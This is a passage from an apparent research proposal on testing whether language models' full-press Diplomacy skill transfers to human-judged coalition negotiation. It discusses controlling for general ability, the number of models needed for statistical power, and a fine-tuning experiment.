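For the negotiation, researchers could write coalition talks among five invented parties, so that the result could not be in any model's training data. The parties would have unequal numbers of seats and would disagree about what their policies cost. Party members, played by people, would have to approve any deal, and the parties would meet again after a simulated crisis. Experienced negotiators would represent the other parties without knowing which model they faced. Before the first session, the researchers would decide how to score what the model's party got,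 whether its members approved the deal and whether the coalition survived the crisis.

They would then have to remove the effect of general ability, using a broad set of tests that have nothing to do with negotiation. Suppose Diplomacy scores correlate at 0.65 with general ability, as they did with Arena ratings, and negotiation scores correlate with it at 0.70. General ability alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.46 between Diplomacy and negotiation (0.65 × 0.70). If the researchers observe 0.60, the correlation that remains after removing general ability is

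(0.60 − 0.65 × 0.70) ÷ √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.27

so an impressive correlation would turn into a modest one. The no-press scores would allow a stricter check. If full-press scores still predict negotiation after the researchers account for no-press scores as well, the talking probably matters, and not just the planning.

A remaining correlation would be hard to detect because each model counts as a single observation, however many games it plays. Detecting a correlation of 0.27 with 80% probability would take about 109 models. With the 49 models in Murphy's Agent Island, the correlation would have to be about 0.39 for the same chance of detection, and with 12 models about 0.76. Many models are also closely related, so the effective number is even smaller.

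A training experiment would need fewer models. Researchers could train some copies of one open-weight model on full-press Diplomacy and others for just as long on the no-press game, then test them all in the same coalition talks. Yan and colleagues have shown that such training is feasible. If the full-press copies got better deals approved by vote, and this held across several separate training runs, that would be much stronger evidence of transfer than any correlation between leaderboards.
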